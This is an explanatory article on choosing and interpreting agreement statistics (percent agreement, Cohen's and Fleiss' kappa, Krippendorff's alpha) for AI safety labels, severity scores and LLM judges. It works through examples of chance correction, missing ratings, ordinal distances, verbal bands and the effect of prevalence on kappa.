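# Choosing agreement statistics for safety labels and pairwise preferences

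## What is being rated, and what is an agreement figure for?

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people or programs, working separately, give the same labels to the same items. Developers of AI language models use such labels to train models away from harmful output and to estimate how often a finished model misbehaves. No instrument measures the harmfulness of a text directly, so the labels are judgments, and a paper that introduces a labelled dataset usually reports a measure of how far the raters agreed. Four common measures are percent agreement, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. They can give very different values for the same labels, so a reader who sees only one may misjudge the data.

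### The labels

The simplest label applies to a single response. For example, a user asks which cleaning products to combine for a stubborn stain, the model recommends bleach with ammonia, and a rater marks the response unsafe. Some schemes offer more than two labels. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators labeled requests that combine text and images with one of four actions for the system: allow, warn, review or refuse.

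A severity score usually applies to something longer, such as a red-team transcript, which records a conversation in which someone tries to make the model misbehave. Suppose a tester poses as a landlord and, over four turns, gets the model to draft a letter threatening a tenant with an invented fine. A rater might give this transcript 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) used a scale of this kind, but had the testers rate their own success. Measuring agreement requires at least two scores per transcript, and a self-rating provides only one, so someone else has to rate the transcript too.

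Researchers often reduce a severity scale to two labels before they compute any statistics, and the cutoff is not always where readers would expect. *Intent Laundering* (2026), a critique of AI safety datasets, rates responses on five levels and then counts "moderately unsafe" as safe.

In a comparison, the rater sees two responses to the same request. For example, a user wants to get even with a noisy neighbour. Response A suggests complaining to the landlord, response B suggests letting down the neighbour's tyres, and the rater picks A as less harmful. Under forced choice, the rater must pick one even if both look equally bad. Ganguli and colleagues used forced choice, asking their testers at each turn which of two responses was more harmful. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on training models to be both safe and helpful, also let its raters answer "Tie", which raises the separate problem of how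 to count ties.

### Who rates, and what the figure supports

Much of this work goes to crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 of them in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, though about 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Other projects use experts. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a phone, two product-operations professionals each reviewed the instruction, the screenshot and the safety protocol without seeing the model's name or the other reviewer's verdict. The third kind of rater is an LLM judge, a language model that receives the rating instructions and returns a label.

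How to interpret an agreement figure depends partly on who the raters are. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, points out that a homogeneous group of experts may agree closely because they share a bias, while a mixed crowd is noisier but may capture real differences of opinion about what is offensive.

Authors use agreement figures to support several claims, including that the instructions were clear. James accepts high agreement as evidence of clear instructions, but says low agreement can come from vague instructions, too little training, or a subject on which people differ. Harm is such a subject. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the testers' own sense of it, so disagreement among those testers would not show that anyone had misread the task.

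A stronger claim is that the labels are reproducible, meaning that other raters with the same instructions would produce the same data within a tolerable margin. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, set out what a study must do before an agreement figure can bear that weight:

- the raters work independently of one another and follow common instructions;
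- the items are independent of each other and form a random sample, or nearly one, of the material in question;
- the raters are of a kind that other researchers could find elsewhere.

Adjudication can easily break the independence condition. If two experts discuss their differences and settle on a label, their final labels agree perfectly but don't show how often a new pair of experts would agree. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* avoids this by computing agreement from the experts' separate labels, before a third expert resolves the differences.

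*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as raters on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the samples. From this, it estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the data. The estimate is indirect because it applies results from models to people, based on earlier findings that models disagree with each other less than people do on safety tasks.

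The claim most specific to AI research is that an LLM judge can stand in for a person. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had six people rate 30 responses each and compared their labels with the judge's. The judge agreed with individual people in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, and people agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because both figures measure agreement between two individual raters. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), on attacks in Indian languages, and *Chain of Risk* (2026), on models that reason before they answer, also cite agreement with people to justify using LLM judges.

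### Percent agreement

For two raters, percent agreement (observed agreement, or Po) is the share of items to which both give the same label. In *Guarding with Judgment*, the two annotators gave the same action label in 23,787 of 27,819 cases, or 85.51%.

This definition doesn't work with three or more raters, because on many items some raters agree and others do not. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe the usual solution, which comes from the statistician Joseph Fleiss. It calculates the proportion of rater pairs that agree on each item, then averages those proportions over all items. The following invented example has five responses and three raters.

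| Response | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | safe | safe | unsafe | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | safe | unsafe | safe | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | safe | safe | safe | 3 of 3 |

Eleven of the fifteen pairs agree, so percent agreement is 73.3%. Averaging across the three pairs of raters gives the same result, because A and B match on 80% of the responses, A and C on 80%, and B and C on 60%. If n raters label a response, u as unsafe and s as safe, the share of agreeing pairs for that response is [u(u − 1) + s(s − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]. For response 2, that is (0 + 2) / 6, or one third.

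Agreement averaged over items can differ from agreement averaged over pairs of raters when some items have more raters than others. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) has people rate prompts on a four-point harm scale and draws 945 pairs of raters from 225 prompts. A prompt with two raters contributes one pair and a prompt with five contributes ten, so a figure pooled over all pairs gives more weight to the prompts that more people rated.

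Papers also use "agreement" for quantities other than percent agreement in this sense. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for applying safety policies to model output, reports that its three annotators were unanimous on 87.7% of responses, averaged over nine datasets. Unanimity is a stricter standard than percent agreement because, with three annotators and two labels, even a split vote contains one agreeing pair out of three. In the table above, unanimity is 60% and percent agreement is 73.3%. If all three *CourtGuard* annotators rated every response with one of two labels, the paper's figure corresponds to percent agreement of about 92%.

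A majority is much easier to reach than unanimity. *SHARD* reports that at least two of its three workers chose the same option for helpfulness on 49 of 50 samples. Three workers picking at random among A, B and Tie would do so on about 78% of samples, so the result is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, counts how often an individual person's label matches the label a language model had already assigned, rather than how often two people agree. The overall figure is 81.6%, and it falls to 72.6% for responses written to be close to the line between safe and unsafe.

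These distinctions matter most when a paper compares two agreement figures. In *Intent Laundering*, the LLM judge matched the consensus of three experts on 90% of 100 responses, while pairs of experts agreed on only 82% on average. The paper concludes that the judge can serve as a reliable automated rater. But a consensus is more stable than one expert's labels, because the other two experts can outvote a mistake. If each expert gives the correct label 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two experts agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of responses, the same as the observed figure. A fourth, equally accurate expert would match the majority of the other three on about 88%. The judge's 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 83% to 95%, is about what that fourth expert would achieve. This may be good enough to justify using the judge, but it isn't evidence that the judge is more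 consistent than an expert.

### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether other raters would give the same labels. Validity is whether the labels are right. Percent agreement counts a shared mistake the same as a shared correct answer. Suppose that in the five-response example, responses 3 and 4 are truly unsafe and the others are safe. Rater B is then correct every time, yet agrees with C on only 60% of the responses. A and C agree on 80%, but that includes response 4, which both wrongly marked safe.

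Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient. They argue that if raters contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not fit the material, but raters who agree may share the same prejudice. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement. For example, a rule such as "mark every response that mentions a weapon as unsafe" would be easy to follow consistently, but raters would have to mark a history lesson that mentions a weapon as unsafe.

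Even perfect consistency in an LLM judge does not show that its verdicts are correct. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which six models released in 2024 and 2025 judged the same responses in English and in translation. One set of responses answered requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. On that set, GPT-4o-Mini gave each response the same safety verdict in all six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other judges, marked most of the English responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Which view is correct depends on what the safety policy is meant to forbid, and somebody has to decide that before any rating starts.

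### Marginal distribution and prevalence

A rater's marginal distribution is the share of items to which that rater gives each label. In the example, A labels 20% of the responses unsafe, while B and C each label 40% unsafe. The pooled share of unsafe labels, across all fifteen labels, is 33%.

B and C have identical marginal distributions and still agree less than any other pair, because they attach the unsafe label to different responses. Authors sometimes overlook that raters can produce similar totals while disagreeing on individual items. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of a widely used set of human preference data, labelled 400 data points a second time. The two passes found 184 and 183 unhelpful responses and 162 and 170 harmful ones, and the audit took this stability as a sign of reliability. Yet Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only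 0.50. Similar totals help someone who wants to know roughly how much of a dataset is harmful, but not someone who will train a model on the individual labels.

Prevalence is the share of items in the rated sample that are truly unsafe. In the example it is 40%, since responses 3 and 4 are unsafe by assumption. In real data nobody knows it exactly, but the share of items that raters label unsafe is an estimate of it. If every rater misses the same subtle harms, that estimate will be too low.

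Prevalence also depends on how the researchers chose the sample, and safety researchers rarely choose at random. *Chain of Risk* checked its judges on a balanced set of 80 examples. *Paved with True Intents* deliberately collected prompts that a strong safety filter had misclassified, which people are also likely to disagree about. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, selected responses by the label its LLM judge had given them, and warns that the raw agreement on this sample does not represent the wider population of responses. These designs are reasonable because a random sample of ordinary traffic might contain hardly any unsafe responses. However, an agreement figure from such a sample cannot be assumed to hold for a deployed system, where the mix of cases is different.

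The mix of labels matters because raters will often agree by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Two raters who each mark 2% of responses unsafe at random will agree on about 96% of them (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.9608). Nearly all of that agreement is on the safe label, so the figure doesn't show whether either rater can recognise an unsafe response.

Real judges can come close to this situation. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, the six judges reached 74% agreement on the safety of the English advice and decision responses, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. On responses to requests involving violence and other overt harms, agreement was 92% and alpha was 0.60.

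## How do kappa and alpha correct for chance, and where do they differ?

A chance-corrected coefficient compares the agreement that raters reached with the agreement they would reach if their labels had no connection to the responses. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa both use the formula

(Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is percent agreement and Pe is expected agreement. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of responses and chance alone would produce 60%. There are 40 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, and the raters covered 30 of them, so the coefficient is 0.75. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative value. Krippendorff's alpha has the same zero and the same maximum, but its formula uses disagreement instead of agreement.

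Unlike percent agreement, which can be counted directly, expected agreement requires an assumption about how uninformed raters would behave. The coefficients differ because they use different assumptions. The hypothetical table below, in which two raters label the same 200 responses, shows how much the choice of assumption matters.

| | Rater 2: unsafe | Rater 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: unsafe | 40 | 50 | 90 |
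| Rater 1: safe | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The raters agree on 140 responses, so Po is 0.70. Rater 1 is stricter, marking 45% of the responses unsafe, compared with 25% for rater 2.

### Expected agreement in the kappas

The crudest assumption is that an uninformed rater would use every label equally often. With two labels, Pe is then 0.5 and the coefficient for the table is 0.40. This coefficient, called S, dates from 1954. Artstein and Poesio recount W. A. Scott's objection, made a year later, that S rises when researchers add a label nobody uses. If the raters here had been offered a third label, "unclear", and neither had used it, Pe would drop to one third and S would rise to 0.55, even though their labels were the same. Scott instead estimated the chance distribution from the labels themselves, and most later coefficients do the same.

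Jacob Cohen's version, from 1960, gives each rater a separate distribution. For each label, it multiplies the share of responses to which rater 1 gave that label by the share to which rater 2 gave it. Pe is the sum of these products:

Pe = 0.45 × 0.25 + 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.525

Cohen's kappa = (0.70 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.368

Scott's coefficient, pi, pools the raters' labels. Scott reasoned that random labels from any rater would follow the real mix of items, and that all the labels together give the best estimate of that mix. Of the two raters' 400 labels, 140 (35%) were "unsafe".

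Pe = 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545

Scott's pi = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.341

Joseph Fleiss extended this to more than two raters in 1971. Po is his pairwise version of percent agreement, and Pe is still the sum of the squared pooled shares. In the five-response example from the previous section, Po was 73.3% and a third of the labels were "unsafe", so Pe is 1/9 + 4/9 = 0.556 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.40.

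Fleiss' kappa has a confusing name. Gwet (2020) points out in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that with two raters it reduces to Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. In the table of 200 responses, Fleiss' kappa is therefore 0.341 and Cohen's is 0.368. If a paper with three or more raters reports only "kappa", the word could refer to at least three coefficients: Fleiss' kappa, which Artstein and Poesio say is the usual meaning in computational linguistics, an extension of Cohen's method that Davies and Fleiss published in 1982, or the average of Cohen's kappa over all pairs of raters. On the five-response example, these are 0.400, 0.412 and 0.419 respectively. The differences are small here, but a reader trying to reproduce a published value needs to know which coefficient the paper used.

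### Expected disagreement in alpha

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) calculates both from a coincidence matrix. For two raters, the researcher enters each response's pair of labels twice, once with rater 1's label first and once with rater 2's first. A response that only rater 1 marked unsafe therefore adds one to the unsafe–safe cell and one to the safe–unsafe cell. The matrix entries add up to the number of labels instead of the number of responses, and they don't show which rater gave which label.

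| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| Safe | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Total | 140 | 260 | 400 |

Observed disagreement is 120/400, or 0.30. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of 400 are different. After the first draw, 399 labels remain, so

De = 2 × 140 × 260 / (400 × 399) = 0.456

alpha = 1 − 0.30 / 0.456 = 0.342

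When the only categories are safe and unsafe, this simplifies to 1 − (n − 1) × o / (u × s), where n is the total number of labels assigned, o is the count in one of the two disagreement cells, and u and s are the numbers of unsafe and safe labels.

For unordered labels and complete data, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only in drawing the second label from the remaining 399. Fleiss' kappa in effect puts the first label back and draws from all 400, so a label can be paired with itself, which slightly inflates expected agreement. Alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa by (1 − Fleiss' kappa) / n, or less than 0.002 in this table. The difference is larger in very small samples. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers judge ten items and agree on six, which gives an alpha of 0.095 and a Scott's pi of 0.048. Both values are too low to show that the labels are reliable, and with a few hundred labels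 the choice between alpha and Fleiss' kappa hardly affects the result.

### Raters who differ in strictness

Cohen's kappa differs from the other two coefficients because of how the 60 disagreements divide between the raters, not because of sample size. In the next table, only that division changes. The 40 responses that both raters marked unsafe and the 100 that both marked safe stay the same.

| Unsafe to rater 1 only | Unsafe to rater 2 only | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Alpha |
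|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 70% | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.342 |
| 50 | 10 | 70% | 0.368 | 0.341 | 0.342 |
| 60 | 0 | 70% | 0.400 | 0.341 | 0.342 |

In the top row both raters mark 35% of responses unsafe, and in the bottom row one marks 50% and the other 20%. Both pairs agree on 70% of responses, but Cohen's kappa is higher for the mismatched pair because its expected chance agreement (Pe) is lower. Two raters who each mark 35% unsafe at random would agree on 54.5% of responses, while raters who mark 50% and 20% at random would agree on 50%. With two raters and two labels, the difference in Pe is half the square of the gap between their unsafe shares, which is 0.20² / 2 = 0.02 in the middle row.

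Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990 as the second of two paradoxes of kappa. The first is that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is rare. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, tested the second paradox by comparing tables with identical percent agreement, first at 60% and then at 90%. Cohen's kappa was again higher where the raters' totals were less alike, which they call "contrary to what is desired". They think a coefficient of agreement should fall, or at least not rise, as raters' habits diverge.

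Such comparisons can mix up the effect of raters differing in strictness with the effect of the overall share of unsafe labels, though. Suppose two raters each label the same 100 responses. Both mark 45 unsafe and 15 safe, the first rater alone marks another 15 unsafe, and the second alone marks another 25 unsafe. In a second pair, both raters mark 25 unsafe and 35 safe, the first alone marks another 35 unsafe, and the second alone marks another 5 unsafe. Each pair agrees on 60% of responses, but Cohen's kappa is 0.13 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second. Fleiss' kappa, which is unaffected by differences in strictness, also rises, from 0.12 to 0.19, because the pooled share of unsafe labels is closer to an even split in the second pair (45%) than in the first (65%). Less than half of the increase in Cohen's kappa therefore comes from the larger difference in strictness.

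Hsu and Field (2003) argued that Cohen's coefficient is the only legitimate choice when raters' totals differ. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) complained that it rewards raters for being dissimilar, but recommended it for most tagging of conversations because raters' habits tend to differ there. Artstein and Poesio think both recommendations wrongly assume that pooled coefficients require raters to have similar distributions. They also find the reward for dissimilarity less paradoxical than it sounds. Observed and expected agreement come from the same labels, and Cohen's method moves some of the disagreement caused by different habits into the chance term. Whether it should do so depends on the coefficient's purpose.

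The bottom row of the table illustrates the case for Cohen's approach. Rater 1 marked unsafe every response that rater 2 marked unsafe, plus some others. The two might agree completely about which responses are worse and differ only in their threshold for calling one unsafe. If so, clearer instructions about the threshold might remove most of the disagreement. In the top row, each rater marks 30 responses unsafe that the other considers safe, so changing the threshold won't fix the disagreement. A team revising its guidelines would be right to find the bottom row more encouraging.

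Agreement studies more often serve a different purpose, which is to check labels that mostly come from one person per item. Several people label a small sample, one person labels each of the remaining thousands of items, and the project uses agreement on the sample as evidence that the full set of labels is reliable. Artstein and Poesio recommend a pooled coefficient here, because every disagreement makes the labels harder to reproduce, whatever caused it. They credit the detailed argument to Krippendorff, who proposed three conditions that a statistic must meet to serve as an index of reliability in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004). I find no good answer to his argument in the defences of Cohen's kappa.

 

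In every row of the table, the two raters' labels conflict on 30% of items, which matters to anyone training a model on just one rater's labels. Comparing the rows by Cohen's kappa is even more misleading if rater 1 is an LLM judge that will replace people and rater 2 is a person. In the bottom row, the judge would label half of the responses unsafe and the person only a fifth, yet this judge has a higher kappa than the one in the top row, which matches the person's rate exactly. Researchers who validate a judge therefore need to publish how often it and the people used each label. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe a bias index that summarizes this gap, calculated as the difference between the two disagreement cells divided by the number of items. It is 0 in the top row, 0.20 in the middle row and 0.30 in the bottom row.

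Artstein and Poesio do leave a role for Cohen's kappa, but their argument concerns validity rather than reliability. They give the example of two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. These two agree less often than like-minded analysts would, but a recommendation they agree on deserves more confidence. Similarly, a response that both a lenient and a strict rater call unsafe is probably unsafe.

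The choice of coefficient matters most with two raters and mediocre agreement. The gap between the coefficients shrinks as agreement rises, and Artstein and Poesio had to experiment a lot to build an example in which Cohen's kappa (0.8013) and Scott's pi (0.7995) fell on either side of 0.80. The gap also shrinks as raters are added. In their study with 18 raters, the pooled and separate methods never differed beyond the third decimal place.

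### Missing ratings

Responses can end up with different numbers of labels because crowdworkers drop out or because a project collects more labels for some items than for others. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels on every response, while alpha requires only two or more. In the five-response example, suppose that rater C never labelled response 4.

| Response | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Safe–safe | Unsafe–unsafe | Mixed | Labels |
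|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | safe | safe | unsafe | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | safe | unsafe | missing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | safe | safe | safe | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

The middle columns show what each response adds to the coincidence matrix. A response with m labels has m(m − 1) ordered pairs of labels, and each pair counts for 1/(m − 1), so the response adds m units in total. Response 2 has three labels and therefore six ordered pairs, of which two match and four do not, and each counts for one half. Response 4 has two labels and two ordered pairs, each counting in full. This weighting gives heavily rated responses less influence than they would have if all rater pairs were pooled with equal weight.

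Observed disagreement is 4/14, or 0.286. There are nine safe labels and five unsafe ones in the pool, so expected disagreement is 2 × 9 × 5 / (14 × 13) = 0.495, and alpha is 1 − 0.286/0.495 = 0.422. With the missing label restored, alpha would be 0.440.

To calculate Fleiss' kappa when a label is missing, the researcher must discard data. Kappa was 0.400 for the complete data, but it rises to 0.625 without response 4 and to 0.524 without rater C, because both omissions also remove disagreements. Having only five responses exaggerates these changes, and their direction is also unpredictable. In a larger example from Krippendorff, four observers code twelve items and leave seven of the 48 cells empty. Alpha is 0.743, while Fleiss' kappa on the eight complete items is 0.64, because the observers happened to agree perfectly on the discarded items that had more than one label.

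Alpha also cannot use every label. The twelfth item in that example has only one label, so there is nothing to compare it with, and Krippendorff drops it and works with 40 of the 41 labels. The formula also doesn't account for why a label is missing. If raters skip the responses they find hardest to judge, alpha will measure agreement only on the easier ones and will probably be too high. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a handbook chapter on the kappas and related coefficients, calls missing ratings an important problem that the literature often overlooks. A paper that reports Fleiss' kappa on incomplete data should at least state what it left out.

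### Distances between labels

So far, any two labels either match or don't. That suits safe and unsafe, but on a severity scale from 0 to 4, a disagreement between 3 and 4 is less serious than one between 0 and 4. Alpha can take this into account by multiplying each disagreement, both observed and expected, by a squared distance. Krippendorff defines several distances, including these:

- **Nominal:** 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't.
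- **Interval:** the squared difference between the values, so 0 against 4 counts 16 times as much as 0 against 1.
- **Ordinal:** the square of the number of labels lying between the two ranks, counting all the labels at the ranks in between and half of those at the two ends.

The ordinal distance depends on how often raters use each rank. In Krippendorff's example with four observers, the lowest three ranks have 9, 13 and 10 labels. The distance from the first rank to the third is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5, or about 506 when squared. If raters had rarely used the middle rank, the first and third would be closer together.

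On those data, alpha is 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. It rises because three quarters of the disagreements are between neighbouring values, which count less under the ordinal and interval distances. Artstein and Poesio show that with the interval distance, which is squared, alpha is one minus the ratio of the variance within items to the variance of all the labels.

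Fleiss' kappa treats all disagreements alike. Cohen's 1968 weighted kappa can weight them by the distance between labels, but it still gives each rater a separate distribution. The choice of distance matters only when there are three or more labels, because binary safety labels allow only one possible disagreement and its distance cancels out. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances can make values hard to interpret, so an alpha for severity scores means little unless the paper names the distance.

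Hayes and Krippendorff propose alpha as the standard measure of reliability because it handles any number of raters, several kinds of scale and incomplete data. This is a good reason to use it when data have gaps or ordered labels, but for two raters with complete binary labels, it has almost no advantage over Scott's pi.

### Where the verbal bands come from

Papers often translate a coefficient into a word. The most common source is a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in medical statistics:

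| Coefficient | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch based these boundaries on their own opinion and gave no evidence for them. Artstein and Poesio say that many medical researchers still find the boundaries appropriate.

The stricter cutoffs of 0.667 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by trained readers. He discussed values of alpha in a 1980 book, and in 1996 Jean Carletta brought his advice into computational linguistics as a rule for kappa. Under this rule, values above 0.80 counted as good reliability, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 allowed tentative conclusions. Krippendorff justified 0.80 by observing that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended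 to be statistically insignificant when the coding was less reliable. This is a practical observation about one use of coded data, and there is no obvious reason to apply the same cutoff to labels for training a safety filter.

Krippendorff's 0.67 threshold had even less support. Artstein and Poesio describe his original wording as "highly tentative and cautious", and by 2004 Krippendorff regarded 0.80 as the minimum for any serious purpose and called even that a low standard. In a 2002 textbook, Neuendorf reviewed several proposals and concluded that everyone would accept 0.90, that 0.80 would do in most situations, and that opinions differed widely below 0.80.

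The two schemes can lead to different conclusions about the same data. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, the audit of preference data described earlier, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 between its two labelling passes. That is moderate agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, but too low for even tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule.

Neither scheme adjusts for the number of labels. Suppose two raters are each right 85% of the time, all labels are equally common, and errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong labels. Their kappa is 0.49 with two labels, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five, and 0.69 with ten. The raters are equally accurate in every case, but their kappa goes from "moderate" to "substantial" because they are less likely to agree by accident when there are more labels.

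A coefficient calculated from a sample is also uncertain, and papers that quote a band often leave out the margin of error. Testing whether kappa is above zero doesn't help much. Cohen considered it trivial to know that agreement was better than chance, since researchers usually expect far more. A confidence interval is more useful, but Gwet found that a standard method of calculating one for Fleiss' kappa is wrong. The formula, which Fleiss and two colleagues published in 1979, assumes that there is no agreement beyond chance, so it is suitable only for testing that hypothesis. Software including SPSS has nevertheless offered it as a general measure of precision.

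Gwet tested the 1979 formula on a simulated population of 3,500 items, each labelled by seven raters with one of five categories. He drew 100,000 samples at each of several sample sizes and checked how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true kappa. With 50 items per sample, the 1979 formula's interval contained it in only 55.8% of samples, compared with 94.9% for his replacement formula. To calculate an interval for alpha, Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping, which means recalculating the coefficient on many random resamples of the data.

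The 1979 formula isn't always so inaccurate. For the table of 200 responses, it gives a standard error of 0.071, close to the 0.069 from Gwet's formula. The 95% interval around a Fleiss' kappa of 0.341 runs from about 0.20 to 0.48, so 200 responses are too few to tell whether agreement is "fair" or "moderate".

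## Why can kappa be low when raters agree on almost every response?

When one label is rare, raters would agree on most responses even if they assigned labels at random at their usual rates, so a few disagreements can make kappa low. This is Feinstein and Cicchetti's first paradox, and safety researchers often encounter it. In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), three language models judged whether a weaker model had failed a test prompt. Each pair of judges agreed on 80–87% of the responses, yet Cohen's kappa was negative for every pair (−0.05 to −0.11) because each judge answered "fail" 90–97% of the time.

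These figures alone don't show whether the judges are bad at recognising a pass or just saw very few passes. Holding their ability constant and changing only the mix of responses helps separate the two explanations.

### The same raters at different prevalence

Suppose two raters each catch 80% of unsafe responses (their sensitivity) and clear 98% of safe ones (their specificity). Suppose also that they err independently, so a mistake by one on a response makes a mistake by the other no more likely.

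If the two raters label 10,000 responses, half of them unsafe, both flag 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the 5,000 unsafe responses, or 3,200, and both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 200. Of the 5,000 safe responses, both clear 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%, or 4,802, and both wrongly flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, or 2. They therefore agree on 8,204 responses, so the observed agreement (Po) is 0.820. Each rater flags 4,000 unsafe and 100 safe responses, which is 41% of the total.

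Pe = 0.41² + 0.59² = 0.516

kappa = (0.820 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.63

Now suppose only 200 of the 10,000 responses are unsafe. Both raters flag 128 of these and both miss 8. Of the 9,800 safe responses, both clear about 9,412 and both flag about 4, so Po rises to 0.955. Each rater flags 160 unsafe responses and 196 safe ones, which together make up 3.56% of the total.

Pe = 0.0356² + 0.9644² = 0.931

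kappa = (0.9552 − 0.9313) / (1 − 0.9313) = 0.35

The next table adds a prevalence of 10%.

| Prevalence | Both say unsafe | Raters disagree | Both say safe | Po | Pe | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.0% | 18.0% | 50.0% | 0.820 | 0.516 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 86.8% | 0.933 | 0.823 | 0.62 |
| 2% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 94.2% | 0.955 | 0.931 | 0.35 |

The raters are equally good in every row, but a larger share of their unsafe labels are false alarms when unsafe responses are rare. At 50% prevalence, 100 of a rater's 4,100 unsafe labels are false alarms, compared with 196 of 356 at 2% prevalence. Because the raters err independently, they rarely raise the same false alarm, so the other rater confirms only 37% of a rater's unsafe labels in the bottom row, down from 78% in the top row. The lower kappa therefore reflects a real drop in the reliability of a single unsafe label.

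The calculation reduces to one formula. Let p be the prevalence and q the share of responses that each rater labels unsafe. Then Po − Pe equals 2p(1 − p)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² and 1 − Pe equals 2q(1 − q), so

kappa = p(1 − p)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / [q(1 − q)]

As unsafe responses become rarer, p approaches zero, but q approaches the false-alarm rate of 2%, so kappa approaches zero. At one unsafe response in 1,000, the raters agree on 96% of responses and kappa is 0.03. If they never raised a false alarm, kappa would rise as prevalence fell, from 0.67 at 50% to 0.80 at 2%. So rare harm lowers kappa when false alarms make up a large part of the unsafe labels, but not by itself.

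*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a common rule of thumb that kappa is higher the closer the two labels are to being equally common. In its example, examiners judged each of 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53 (88%), with 52 "yes" and one "no". Kappa was 0.18. When the paper changed the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and kept the disagreements the same, kappa was 0.77. The same examiners could have produced both sets of counts. If each is right about 94% of the time, whether the correct verdict is "yes" or "no", they would on average produce the original counts when the correct verdict is "no" for one eye in 60, and the rearranged counts when it is "no" for half.

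For raters who are equally accurate on both labels, kappa peaks when the two labels are equally common. The two safety raters are more accurate on safe responses than on unsafe ones, so their kappa peaks at 0.68 when about 26% of responses are unsafe. When 90% are unsafe, their kappa is 0.27, which is lower than when 2% are unsafe.

In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) say that the problem becomes evident once the more common label applies to over 60% of items. That threshold seems too low, because the drop in kappa at 60% is too small to matter. If two raters agree on 85% of items, and each is as accurate on one label as on the other, kappa is 0.70 when the labels are evenly split, 0.69 when the more common label applies to 60% of items, and 0.46 when it applies to 90%.

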